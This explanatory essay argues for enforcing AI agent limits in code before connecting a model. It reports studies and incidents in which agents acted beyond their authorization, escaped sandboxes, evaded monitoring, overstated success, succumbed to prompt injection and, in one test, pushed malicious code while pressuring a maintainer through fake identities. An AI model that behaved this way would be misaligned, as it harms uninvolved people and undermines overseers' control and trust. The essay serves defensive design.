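# Designing an AI Agent's Boundaries Before Adding the Language Model

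## How an agent is built and where its limits can be placed

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, receives their results and continues towards a goal. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can answer a question about a shop's refund policy, but as part of an agent it can also look up the order and send the money back. Because agents can change files, databases and bank balances, their builders have to decide what an agent may do and which part of the system enforces those limits. Many engineers argue that builders should set these limits in ordinary software before they connect a model.

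IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that definitions of "agent" vary. The programmer Willison (2025) reported a short one from a workshop by the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." The definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, also depends on the loop. Under that definition, a program that calls a model once to summarise a complaint and then files the summary is not an agent, because nothing that happens afterwards feeds back into another choice.

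### The parts

The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else, including building the model's input, running its tool calls and keeping the loop going. Anthropic, for example, calls its coding product Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Some engineers call all or part of this software a "scaffold". *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the older meanings of "harness". Programmers have long used the word for software that runs tests, and machine-learning researchers for software that scores models. Macedo defines an agent harness by four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what goes into the model's input, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. In everyday usage, many people would call something a harness even if it failed the last condition.

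A tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. The harness gives the model each tool's name, purpose and parameters. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a text request to the harness in a fixed format. The call has no effect until the harness acts on it.

Stored state is whatever the system keeps from one step to the next. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, so an agent's apparent memory is a file or database that ordinary software maintains. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, including all earlier tool calls and their results. Models accept only a limited amount of text, so when the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

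The environment is everything the tool calls can reach: files, company databases, payment systems, websites, other people's inboxes.

### One request through the loop

For example, a shop's support agent might have three tools, for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

1. The harness assembles the input. It contains the shop's written instructions (refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery), the descriptions of the three tools, and the customer's message.
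2. The model outputs a tool call: look up order 4417.
3. The harness runs the query and appends the result to the input. The order was a kettle for $64, delivered nine days ago.
4. The harness calls the model again with the longer input. The output this time is a tool call to refund $64 on order 4417.
5. The harness passes the request to the payment provider, the money moves, and the harness appends the confirmation.
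6. On the third call the model outputs an ordinary message to the customer and no tool call. The harness delivers the message and the loop stops.

Codex runs on the same cycle, with the same stopping condition. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, describes a version with a step that the shop's agent lacks, in which the system validates the model's proposed action before executing it. Without that step, the payment provider receives in step 5 whatever amount the model writes in step 4.

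### Probabilistic output and deterministic rules

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one. Two runs on the same input can draw different tokens at any position, and each token drawn changes the probabilities for the next.

Engineers can make a model always pick the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, but outputs from commercial services still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can produce a slightly different sum and occasionally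 a different token.

A coded rule is deterministic, meaning it gives the same result for the same input and state. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write such a step as *s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ, *x*ₖ), where *s*ₖ is the state before the step, *x*ₖ is the input and *s*ₖ₊₁ is the state after it. Suppose the shop has a rule that allows a refund if the amount is no higher than the price paid and no earlier refund exists for the order. The rule allows a $64 refund on order 4417 every time it runs, until a refund is issued and the state changes.

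Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents vary by giving six models 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or finding an email, and running each task ten times. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request, so any difference between runs began with the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated runs scored 0.87 for the order in which the model called tools and 0.69 for the arguments, the values it filled into each call. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well vary less.

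In that experiment, most of the variation in arguments was harmless and did not predict whether a run succeeded, whereas variation in the choice and order of tools did. This is reassuring for search phrases but less so for refunds, where the amount is an argument. Mandl and colleagues ask a useful question, which is what differences survive into later processing. Changing the amount of a refund changes the shop's position, but rewording an apology does not.

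A model can be made to give the same output every time it receives the same prompt, and Thinking Machines explains how to remove the effect of server load. The model would still be harder to predict than the shop's rule. Reid and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's output. Anyone who reads code can also work out what refund the shop's rule will propose for a new complaint, but no one can work this out from a model's parameters.

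A deterministic rule can still be wrong. If the programmer stored prices in cents and refund amounts in dollars, the rule would compare 6,400 with 6,400 and approve a $6,400 refund on a $64 kettle every time. A less obvious failure can occur in Claude Code, which lets users block commands by their text. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns in its documentation that this kind of rule is not a security boundary around the program it names.

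### Boundaries and stated limits

Suppose a company does not want its agent to delete files. It can write "do not delete files" in the prompt. This is a stated limit, which the model receives only in words and which holds only if the model follows it. The company can instead run the agent under an operating-system account that has no permission to delete files. If the model outputs a delete command and the harness runs it, the operating system returns an error and the file is not deleted. This is a boundary, a limit that code or infrastructure outside the model enforces whatever the model outputs. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe such limits as ones that "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

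Products often describe a limit in the prompt and also enforce it in code. Codex puts a message into the model's input that describes which folders it may write to and whether it has network access. It enforces those limits on shell commands with a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes. If they don't, describing a limit in the prompt does not enforce it.

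A stated limit can also drop out of the input. According to Anthropic's glossary, when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, instructions that the user gave only in that conversation may be lost. The account without delete permission avoids this problem because its restriction was never part of the text. But the restriction covers only what its author specified, so an account that can't delete a file but can write to it can still erase its contents.

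### Four places for a boundary

Boundaries can sit at four points around the loop. For the shop's agent they might look like this:

| Place | Moment in the loop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | The harness assembles the input | Code checks the customer's login and supplies only that customer's orders |
| Between proposal and execution | The model has output a tool call and the harness has not yet run it | Code refuses a refund higher than the price paid |
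| Around the environment | The tool call runs | The payment account can refund only the original card, up to $500 a day |
| Where a person takes over | The loop pauses | Code holds any refund above $200 until a member of staff approves it |

Before calling the model, ordinary code controls what the model receives. It can leave out data, so that one customer's address cannot turn up in a reply to another, and it can leave out tools. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes the tool's description from the model's input. Code can also skip the model and send a standard reply when the 30 days have passed.

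Once the model has proposed a tool call, a policy check can allow it, refuse it or refer it to someone. The check examines the specific request, including its order number and amount, which did not exist when the harness built the input. Claude Code tests each call against rules that deny, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow, and applies the first rule that matches. Mandl and colleagues allow for a later check, at the end of a whole stretch of work, and treat everything the model has produced until then as a draft. This suits code that hasn't yet been merged into the product but not a refund, and they accept that an irreversible effect may need a check before it happens.

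Some products put a second model at this point. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to review actions in the user's place, and *How we contain Claude across products* by Anthropic reports that it catches roughly 83% of overeager actions. Such a reviewer is separate from the first model, but its output is also probabilistic, so it is not a boundary in the strict sense.

Limits around the environment apply whether or not anyone has understood the request. According to a University of Vermont guide, the operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox on each shell command and every program the command starts, whatever the command tries to do. The sandbox does not govern Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so the permission rules have to cover it. Other limits of this type include read-only database accounts and egress controls, which restrict where data may be sent from a sandbox.

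These limits largely determine the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic separates this from the likelihood of a failure, the other half of the risk. If the shop's agent uses a payment account with no restrictions, its blast radius includes the entire balance. With the cap in the table, the direct loss from refunds is at most $500 a day, a figure the designer can work out without knowing anything about the model. The agent could still do harm through the emails it sends and the customer records it reads.

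The remaining place for a limit is the point of escalation, where the agent stops and passes a decision to a person or to a more restricted process, such as the same agent without its refund tool, able only to take a message. IMDA describes a range of arrangements, from a person who approves every action to one who only reviews the records afterwards, and gives payments above a set amount as a typical case for approval. The trigger can be a deterministic rule, and the harness can hold the payment until an answer arrives. The person's answer can still vary, since two members of staff may judge the same cracked kettle differently. If the instruction to ask for help appears only in the prompt, the escalation is itself a stated limit, because the loop carries on unless the model outputs a request for help.

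## The argument for setting boundaries first

The case for placing limits outside the model rests on four premises:

1. At each action, a model has some chance of making an error.
2. Over many actions, at least one error becomes likely.
3. A stated limit works only if the model reads and applies it correctly, so the component that makes the errors also has to prevent them.
4. A boundary works whatever the model outputs.

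The conclusion is that builders should set limits outside the model on the damage its errors can do. This follows only if the errors are costly and the limits cost less than they save. An agent that suggests titles for holiday photos also makes errors, but few people would pay to contain them.

### How well the premises hold

Some wrong actions would occur even with a perfect model. Jones (2026), in *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production*, describes a customer who asks for a new shipping address on account 123. A typing error in the support ticket changes the number to 132. The model reads the ticket correctly, the agent updates that account, and the customer database reports success. Jones concludes that better prompts and stronger models can improve an agent's responses but can't guarantee its actions. He proposes a policy check that compares each update with the change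 the customer approved. The check catches this error only if the record of that approval comes from somewhere other than the mistyped ticket.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but Anthropic warns that they are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found a similar pattern when they ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks. The strongest models had the highest rates of "meltdown", in which an agent starts repeating tool calls or contradicting its earlier results. The researchers attribute these rates, which reached 19%, to the models' more ambitious plans. Newer models may well do better.

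A limit stated in the prompt can fail even when the model tries to follow it. The shop's prompt, for example, sets a 30-day limit on refunds. Suppose a customer complains on 20 November about an order that arrived on 3 October, and the model misreads the arrival date as 3 November. The model then concludes that the order qualifies for a refund. The limit doesn't catch the mistake because the model uses the same misread date to apply it.

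*Parallax* (2026) argues that prompts, output filters and training improve a model's judgements but do not constrain its actions. Deliberate attacks are another reason to enforce limits outside the prompt. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that an attacker cannot talk a deterministic policy evaluator into ignoring its rules. Stating limits in the prompt can still help, since a model that follows a limit 99 times in 100 prevents most violations.

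By definition, a boundary works whatever the model outputs, so the practical question is whether a given piece of software is one. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The people who built that sandbox had presumably thought it would hold.

### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a month, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being an error. The chance of at least one error in a month is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten actions a month, it would be about 1%.

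In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for the model to obey, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, they succeeded about 5–6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, each with exactly a 0.1% chance of success, the rate would have been nearly 10%, so the simple formula gives the right order of magnitude here but not the exact figure.

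In the invented example, the agent makes one error a month on average. If every error is destructive and costs $100,000, the expected monthly loss is the number of errors multiplied by the cost of each, or $100,000. The company could buy a model that makes a tenth as many errors, or set a boundary that caps the damage from each error at $500.

| Expected monthly loss | No cap | $500 cap on each error |
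|---|---|---|
| Original model, one error a month | $100,000 | $500 |
| Model ten times better | $10,000 | $50 |

Without the cap, the model would have to be 200 times better to bring the loss down to $500. The two improvements multiply because the better model reduces the number of errors and the cap reduces the cost of each one.

The cap reduces the expected loss far more than the better model does because $500 is tiny compared with $100,000, but some jobs don't allow such a low cap. An agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers, for example, has to be able to send large sums. If the lowest workable cap is $50,000, the cap alone leaves an expected loss of $50,000, and the better model alone reduces the loss more.

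Caps also create work for staff, who have to handle legitimate payments that exceed them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* identifies this friction as a critical challenge in field testing. When policies are too narrow, the agent becomes much less useful and developers turn the protection off, which in this example would bring back the $100,000 loss.

Better models can also make each error more damaging, because people trust them with more. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors and the company in the example responds by exposing twenty times as much money to each one, its expected loss doubles to $200,000 a month.

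### When errors are correlated

Real errors are not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls the assumption of independent errors "a useful null model", meaning a baseline for comparison, and says that experiments have not confirmed it as a law. The survey finds that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

One reason to set boundaries first is that an early mistake can affect everything after it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. All of those reports followed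 from the same false belief about who had received the message. An account without administrator rights would have prevented the renaming, but not the misdirected message or the wait.

Wang and colleagues had Claude classify 95 failed runs under a written protocol. In the median run, the original fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

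Errors also cluster on particular tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on simulated retail support. It succeeded on 61% of single attempts, and it succeeded on all eight of eight attempts 25% of the time. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the second figure would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the model must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

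If errors are correlated, so that they still average one per 1,000 actions but arrive only in bursts of 100, a burst begins about once every 100 months. The chance that a given month contains an error falls from 63% to about 1%. With the $500 cap on each error, the expected loss is still $500 a month, because the average number of errors has not changed. But the loss is now concentrated in the rare month with a burst, which costs $50,000.

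A cap on each action therefore gives weak protection when the agent keeps acting on a mistaken belief. A cap on the total works much better, since a limit of $500 a month would hold the loss in that bad month to $500. The payment account in the shop example has a total cap of $500 a day.

Correlated errors also make a second model less useful as a reviewer. If the reviewer misses one error in ten, and its misses are unrelated to the first model's mistakes, errors fall from 0.1% of actions to 0.01%, but they fall very little if both models misread the same tickets.

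*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more in their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

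These are test questions, and a reviewer with different information from the first model may make fewer of the same errors. The most useful figure is a catch rate measured on the first model's actual errors, such as Anthropic's figure for auto mode, because it accounts for any errors the two share.

Coded rules have correlated errors too, like the rule that confused cents with dollars, but a single test can expose such a mistake.

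### Least privilege

Engineers were making much the same argument about ordinary programs fifty years ago. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) described an operating system that many people used at once, and set out the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated that the principle primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", which is the idea of limiting the blast radius.

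Two of their other principles have counterparts in agent design. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, much as a policy check examines every tool call. Fail-safe defaults start from no access and add permissions one by one. Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with suggesting this in 1965.

They also distinguished protection from mistake prevention. A mechanism that users can deliberately bypass may prevent many accidents, but they thought it had little value as protection against someone trying to get past it. A stated limit resembles such a mechanism. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task has no hostile purpose, but its action is not a slip either. For this behaviour, builders need protection that withstands deliberate attempts to bypass it.

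Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. The designer of a payroll program can list the files it needs, but the person setting an agent's permissions may not know what its next task will be. Jones suggests granting authority for one approved action at a time, such as changing the shipping address on account 123, and having that authority expire after use. This suits requests that name a definite change. It helps less when a customer writes "please sort out my order", because nobody has yet approved a specific action.

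### Why "first" and not just "also"

Nothing so far shows that boundaries have to come first, so that claim needs its own reasons. A company that connected a model in January and added the $500 cap in March would have the same protection from March onwards as one that started with the cap.

One reason to set boundaries first is that rules tend to end up in the prompt if the model is there from the start. *Where LLMs Belong in Agentic Systems* (Sahakyan, 2026) is the last article in a four-part series and the first to add language models to the workflows. Sahakyan warns that when a model selects the tools, decides when to retry and judges when the task is complete, "control logic migrates into prompts".

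In the shop, this could happen one line at a time. Someone notices a refund on a late claim and adds a line to the prompt, and a month later someone else adds a line about gift cards. When the shop later wants to enforce its refund policy in code, a programmer has to work out the policy from twenty such lines. Jones adds that when each agent's permissions are written in its prompt, the rules can drift as teams add models and tools.

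Another reason to set boundaries first is that they can be tested without the language model. A tester can replace it with a mock model, a small program that returns outputs the tester wrote in advance. To test the refund limit, the tester has the mock model request a $6,400 refund on order 4417 and connects the harness to a fake payment provider that records every request it receives. The test passes if the harness refuses the refund and the fake provider receives no request. The tester can then try a refund on another customer's order, or the same refund twice.

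The mock produces the $6,400 error on every run, whereas a real model might make it once in 1,000 runs. At that rate, the tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

In *Reliability at the core*, Bilaniuc (2026) follows a similar order in building Kept, an open-source agent that handles refunds and returns for online shops. Bilaniuc's rules include both defining the state machine before writing the code and testing every transition. The state machine is a map of the situations the system can be in and the permitted moves between them.

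Testing with a mock is a better argument for keeping limits separate from the model than for building them first. A team that already has a model can swap in a mock later if its limits are in code, but a mock can't test limits that are only in the prompt. Mock tests also cover only the outputs that someone thought to write.

The last reason to set boundaries first is that access is hard to take back. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that withdrawing a user's access to a file while it is in use may severely disrupt that user. They also mentioned doubts about whether designers can successfully add protection to a system built without it. Controlled sharing was one of Multics's initial goals, and Saltzer credits this for how thoroughly its designers built in protection. Staff at a company may have organised their work around what an agent can do, possibly without anyone knowing which of its permissions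 they rely on.

Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults strengthens this point. If an agent starts with too little access, a task fails and someone soon notices. Excess access doesn't stop anything from working, so it may go unnoticed until it does harm. This seems the best reason for starting with tight limits, because it applies even to a team that keeps its prompts and code in good order.

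The main argument against setting boundaries first is that some limits become apparent only when a real model runs. In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, a team at the software company Salesforce describes an architecture that left arithmetic, scheduling and optimisation to the model. The team says reliability improved dramatically once it separated this work from tasks that needed reasoning.

Anthropic missed a gap in the boundary around one of its products. The product could send data only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside report then showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. Testing with a mock model would have revealed this gap only if a tester had already thought of it.

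Even Multics was not designed entirely in advance. Saltzer says that its designers articulated their principles during the project. They also removed one safeguard after trying it. The system had warned users who granted access to a nonexistent person, but the designers noticed that the warning revealed who had an account.

Before it chooses a model, a shop knows that no refund should exceed the price paid, but it can't know whether staff should review refunds above $200 or above $80. That depends on how many requests arrive and how often the model gets them wrong. The shop can find out by running the real model on copies of old orders with a fake payment provider, so mistakes don't lose any money.

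The defensible claim is therefore that a team should set boundaries before the agent gets access to real money and data, which may be some time after the team first connects a model. This claim rests on engineers' experience and reasoning. None of these writers compares teams that set boundaries first with teams that added them later.

### Three versions of the argument

People who accept the argument disagree about how much a model should decide inside the boundaries.

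In Sahakyan's version, which is the strictest, the model may propose, explain, classify or summarise, but it never decides when execution proceeds. For the cracked kettle, code would look up the order, have the model classify the complaint, then calculate and issue the refund. Under the definition used here, such a system is hardly an agent, because the model does not choose the actions. The model's errors can still affect what happens. If it labels a damage claim as a late delivery, the code follows the wrong branch, but still one that a programmer wrote.

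The four premises support a cap on damage, but not a fixed order of steps, since a cap can work without one. Sahakyan's version needs a further premise, that letting the model choose the path causes problems even when no single action does much harm. The problems Sahakyan gives are that decisions become opaque, failures are difficult to reproduce, and it is unclear who is responsible. These are strong reasons for a bank that must explain each decision to a regulator, but weaker ones for debugging a program, where each step depends on what the last one revealed.

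*Parallax* is less strict. It requires that the part of a system that reasons about actions be unable to execute them, and it puts an independent validator between that part and the one that executes. A model can still choose each next step. In an ordinary harness the model already produces only text, so most of the added safety would have to come from the validator.

Anthropic advises builders to contain the agent's environment before steering the model's behaviour. The model can then act freely within hard limits. The support agent could check the order, ask for a photograph or query the courier in whatever sequence seemed useful, while the payment account limited what it could spend. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, also separates limits on an agent's authority from limits on how it reasons. In the same article, Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company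 Lyft warns that overly scripted workflows can prevent agents from handling situations their developers did not foresee. Lyft sends sensitive fraud and safety issues to people, but does not prescribe every step the agent takes.

This version follows most directly from the four premises. It also assumes that limits on access can contain most of the serious damage, which is reasonable for refunds and deleted files. That assumption is less convincing for an agent whose ordinary work is risky, such as one that answers customers' legal questions, because giving a harmful answer requires the same permissions as giving a good one.

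That gap is the main reason to treat boundaries as one layer among several. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which tested rules in a simulated society of agents, found that enforcement at the point where agents interact gave the strongest guarantees. Harms that depend on how a permitted action is interpreted are still left to monitoring and to alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that boundaries also need several layers, because guardrails on what users ask cannot replace controls on low-level execution.

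Adding layers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. A spending cap and a model that reviews emails probably do, while two similar models reading the same ticket may not. Anthropic also recommends overlapping defences, so its position differs from the layered one mainly in specifying which layer to build first. The shop has reason to follow both, since its $500 cap does not stop an email from promising a customer money the shop does not owe.

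## Whether models keep to limits that are only stated

If models always followed their instructions, the shop could write "never refund more than the price paid" in the prompt and do without the coded check. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of test tasks called AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents stay within a user's request. It counts out-of-authorization actions, which are actions the user did not authorize, whether or not they do harm. For example, if a customer asks the shop's agent whether it is too late to cancel order 4417 and the agent cancels it, that is an out-of-authorization action even if the customer would have cancelled anyway.

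### How AuthorizationBench works

Every task has an authorization contract with three parts. The instruction is the user's request in ordinary language. The completion criteria describe what counts as finishing the task. The out-of-authorization actions are specific things an agent might do along the way that the user did not authorize.

In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and allows it to consult a forum. The contract lists posting through the user's account as out of authorization. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. The researchers score task completion and authorization separately, and one listed action puts a run out of authorization, so this run completed the task but broke the contract.

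The agent receives the instruction but not the list. The rules for building tasks also exclude any visible text that would reveal the boundary, so the forum instruction could not have included "do not post". The limits in AuthorizationBench therefore mostly follow from the user's request, and a model might do better with an explicit prohibition.

The tasks run in a sandbox of simulated services that deliberately leaves the forbidden path open. If the sandbox had blocked the forum post, every agent would have passed, whether or not it would have kept to the request without the block. The permitted path works too, so an agent never has to overstep to finish the task. The run continues after the agent completes the task because some agents overstep afterwards.

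Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They found these in online forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task, then made 242 more tasks by changing the setting, the potential harm or the pressure on the agent. They ran all 286 tasks on four models, in three harnesses, at two levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through before it acts), for a total of 6,864 runs.

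### One run in five

Agents acted outside their authorization in 1,315 of those runs, or 19.2%. Across combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both were high-effort runs in OpenAI's harness. The table pools the three harnesses.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
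| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

More reasoning made no difference overall, though it seems to have helped GPT-5.6 Sol and hurt Claude Sonnet 5. Chance alone would not easily explain either change. The harness also mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. The harnesses differ in their standing prompts and in how they manage the conversation, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

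Agents completed 92% of the tasks, but in 19.1% of the completed runs they did something they weren't authorized to do. A team that tracks only its agent's completion rate would miss these unauthorized actions.

The prospect of harm made little difference to whether agents took forbidden actions. The researchers built 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct damage, such as losing data or exposing private information. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would do damage and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. A cap on damage does not prevent violations that do no direct damage, such as deleting promotional emails when the user asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues argue that these violations still matter because they erode the user's trust and control.

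Another 87 pairs varied the source of the pressure on the agent. In one version, a third party had planted text that commanded the forbidden action or forged permission for it. In the other, the pressure came from ordinary work, such as a vague request, an outdated instruction or a permitted route that took more steps than the forbidden one. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs under malicious injection and in 23.5% under benign pressure. Developers have worked hard to train models to resist injection, which may explain part of the gap. The result suggests that the shop should worry about unclear tickets as well as hostile ones, though an attacker can still aim for the most damaging action available.

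Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. Agents finished within their authorization in 75.7% of single runs, and in all three runs 63.6% of the time. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent, the second figure would be about 43% (0.757³), so failures cluster on particular tasks, as they did for GPT-4o in retail support. This helps builders somewhat, because a task that fails repeatedly is easier to find in testing.

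### How far the 19.2% applies

Ordinary work probably produces far fewer failures than this figure suggests, because every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped and includes a pressure that might lead an agent to do so again. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by Selena Zhang (2026) at the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in about another 2%. Some of these agents merged code without authorization. The comparison is loose because these categories only partly overlap with those in AuthorizationBench.

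In other respects, 19.2% could be too low. The researchers count only the actions on each task's list, and an agent may overstep in ways not listed. They also limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, which leaves out failures that develop over days.

A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs, and its verdicts on authorization matched a human annotator's in 97 of 100 sampled runs. In one of the other three, a user had asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The annotator classified this as going beyond the request, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Code that passed on only the date field would have kept the other details from being sent, though somebody would still have had to choose that rule.

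The study does not test enforcement, so it does not show how many of the 1,315 runs a boundary would have stopped. A forum account that could read but not post would have prevented the reply with the sensitive code. It is harder to see what would stop an agent from putting too much information into an email it has to send. The results do not count these two kinds of failure separately.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

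The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, states that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that nine of those ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs in total.

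In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The agents had a stated task and a list of out-of-scope targets. The list did not name the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI had not told the agents to avoid acting against or deceiving people on the open internet, because it had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task could not be solved within its scope. Agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

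Software did enforce one limit. The agents ran in virtual machines, simulated computers that separated them from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out, so the incident is little evidence of how strong that barrier was. The agents had open access to the public internet, and the developers' filters against misuse were off, because AISI wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

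AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert. It then began adding finer network controls to these exercises, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Internet access, previously standard in its cyber tests, now needs a specific justification. AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which is the argument for boundaries.

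### When the limit is explicit

The July agents had no instruction that ruled out what they did, so the incident alone can't show whether such an instruction would have worked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

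They then added a section that told the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit rule cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, far more than the facts about the maintainer did. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The rule was in a summary that contained conflicting statements. A company would normally put it in the main instructions, where it might work better. Even so, a limit that fails in about one run in eight is a poor defence against such a serious action.

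### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers behaviour that the company considered significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that was behind a token or a fee, and went past the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

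In the form case, the agent was technically able to act but should have held back. In the other three, software was supposed to block the agent and failed. These cases are evidence against trusting the model, but also against assuming that any limit in code is a boundary.

Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This is a blunter measure than restricting a tool, but it leaves fewer gaps to check. The disclosure also prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

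After the July incidents, Anthropic had already added a check to its test environments. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. If it flags either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, it can stop only the attempts it detects.

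### Newer models

Some newer models overstep stated limits far less often. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a stated target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. If every new model improved this much, many companies could reasonably rely on stated limits for all but their most dangerous actions.

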